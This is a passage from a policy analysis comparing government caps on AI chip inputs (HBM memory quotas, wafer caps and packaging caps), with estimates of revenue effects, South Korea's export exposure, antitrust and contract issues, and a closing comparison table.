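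A quota might not enrich the makers overall, because most of their revenue comes from ordinary DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026, HBM brought in about $20 billion and ordinary DRAM about $180 billion. If makers halved HBM production and used the freed capacity to produce 17% more ordinary DRAM, and the price of ordinary DRAM fell by 25%, their revenue from it would fall by about $22 billion a quarter. They would then be slightly worse off even if their HBM revenue doubled.

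The makers would therefore have a reason to leave the freed lines idle or delay new factories. This would remove most of the benefit to phone and PC buyers. Governments could grant each quota only if the maker uses the freed lines for ordinary memory. Expansion by Chinese makers of ordinary DRAM would also limit how high the three companies could keep prices.

### Taxing or auctioning the quota

Auctioning the quota could raise a large sum. The estimate of 4.3 billion gigabytes for 2026, together with TrendForce's forecast of 50–60% growth, implies 6.5–6.9 billion gigabytes in 2027. If a cap halved that amount and the price doubled from TrendForce's forecast of $3.70 per gigabit, buyers would pay about $100 billion a year more for the remaining memory than they would have at the forecast price. This figure is rough because nobody knows how far the price would rise.

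A tax could also raise money, but it would control production less reliably than a cap, because a cap fixes the quantity while a tax raises the price and lets buyers decide how much to purchase. The tax would also have to be very high, because memory is a small part of the cost of a complete system. To make a Rubin rack 50% more expensive, the tax would have to be about $220 per gigabyte, four times Bernstein's price for the memory.

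Countries would have to agree on who received the money. An executive at TechInsights estimated that the United States would account for 97% of HBM demand in 2026 (박, 2026, *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다*). If South Korea auctioned the quotas of Samsung and SK Hynix, most of the money would come from American companies. The United States might accept this as compensation for South Korea's losses, or it might demand a share. A cap on logic wafers would raise the same issue with Taiwan.

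### South Korea's exposure

South Korea exported more than $800 billion of goods in the first nine months of 2026, according to Ganglani, and was on course to exceed $1 trillion for the year. Samsung and SK Hynix earn about $65 billion a year from HBM at the rate Bernstein estimated for the third quarter. If a cap halved the volume they sold and prices stayed the same, they would lose about $33 billion, or 3% of the country's exports. Higher prices could make up that loss, but a fall in the price of ordinary memory could add to it.

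South Korea would face a similar danger if AI spending slowed without any cap. The Bank of Korea estimated in October that exports could be as much as $100 billion lower than it had forecast if large American technology companies cut their investment. A logic cap would not protect South Korea either, because companies that built fewer accelerators would buy less HBM. But South Korea could earn more per unit of HBM under a memory cap because supply would be scarce, whereas under a logic cap the extra money from scarcity would go to TSMC or Taiwan.

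A cap on HBM would cause disputes over existing contracts. SK Hynix's long-term agreements cover memory in general, not just HBM, but a cap could still force it to cancel HBM deliveries or offer ordinary DRAM instead. Contracts often excuse a seller when a government order prevents delivery, but customers who had prepaid would want their money back. Governments could reduce these disputes by announcing the cap early and exempting some signed orders, but that would delay the cap's effect.

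New factories are a larger commitment. 박 reports that Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend 800 trillion won, or about $600 billion, on four memory factories in the southwest of South Korea. The government has promised to support the power and water supply. Much of this investment could still be used under an HBM cap, because the same factories can make ordinary DRAM, but equipment for forming TSVs and stacking dies would lose most of its value.

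The companies would still have reason to object. Another TechInsights executive expects the Chinese company CXMT to concentrate its expansion on ordinary DRAM for now. This would increase competition in that market and push the Korean companies towards HBM, which a cap would limit. According to CSIS, all three memory makers already oppose government intervention in the shortage, arguing that it would distort the market.

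Competition law would prevent the makers from arranging a cap among themselves. Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million. A cap would therefore need a law or treaty that set the quotas and ordered the companies to follow them.

Even then, foreign buyers might sue. American companies once sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices and limiting supply, and the makers replied that Chinese law had required it. A jury awarded damages in 2013, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 out of respect for the Chinese government's role. Countries that agreed to an HBM cap could avoid years of similar litigation by passing explicit antitrust exemptions. These should apply only to the quota, so that memory makers could not use it as an excuse for fixing the price of ordinary memory.

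### A packaging cap

Governments could also limit advanced packaging. AI companies already use most of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, so a cap would take little capacity from phone and PC makers. It would also restrict every accelerator that uses CoWoS, whether the buyer wants it for pretraining or decode.

The cap would have to cover companies besides TSMC, because an agreement that covered only CoWoS would shift work to them. Chiam and colleagues report that ASE, its subsidiary SPIL and Amkor can do this kind of packaging, and that Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200s for China. Amazon and Google are adopting Intel's alternative, EMIB, for some of their accelerators.

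New packaging capacity is also quicker to build than a memory or logic factory. TSMC increased its CoWoS packaging capacity by nearly 70% in 2025, and a country that left an agreement might expand just as fast. Other countries would have less time to respond than if that country had to build memory or logic factories.

Idle packaging lines would have little other use, so other users would benefit from the logic wafers and DRAM that AI companies no longer needed, as they would under the other caps. Designers could weaken the cap by using SPHBM4, the version of HBM that connects through an ordinary package substrate, or by using SRAM instead of HBM. The cap would have to limit the total area of interposers rather than the number of packages, because designers could otherwise put as much logic and memory as possible into each package.

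Packaging would therefore work better as a second check on undeclared stacks and logic dies than as the only control.

### The options compared

The table gives ratings for each option on the five sources of cost. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, and they assume that each cap initially prevents the same number of accelerators. An HBM cap has a much lower cost than a cap on all leading-edge wafers. Its cost advantage over a cap on AI wafers is much smaller and comes mainly from easier monitoring.

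| Source of cost | HBM cap | Cap on all leading-edge wafers | Cap on AI wafers only | Packaging cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to other users | Low | Very high in 2025, falling as AI's share grows | Low | Low |
| Value of freed capacity | High, if makers convert lines to ordinary DRAM | Low, since phones and PCs would lack processors | High, but designers would use more HBM per die | High for logic and DRAM, low for packaging lines |
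| Substitution | Medium: more logic, SRAM or other memory | Low for AI, if the cap covers every advanced process | Medium: more memory per die, or chips outside the definition | High: other packaging companies and methods |
| Monitoring | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Who collects the scarcity price, without a tax or auction | Memory makers, mainly in South Korea | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC and other packaging companies |
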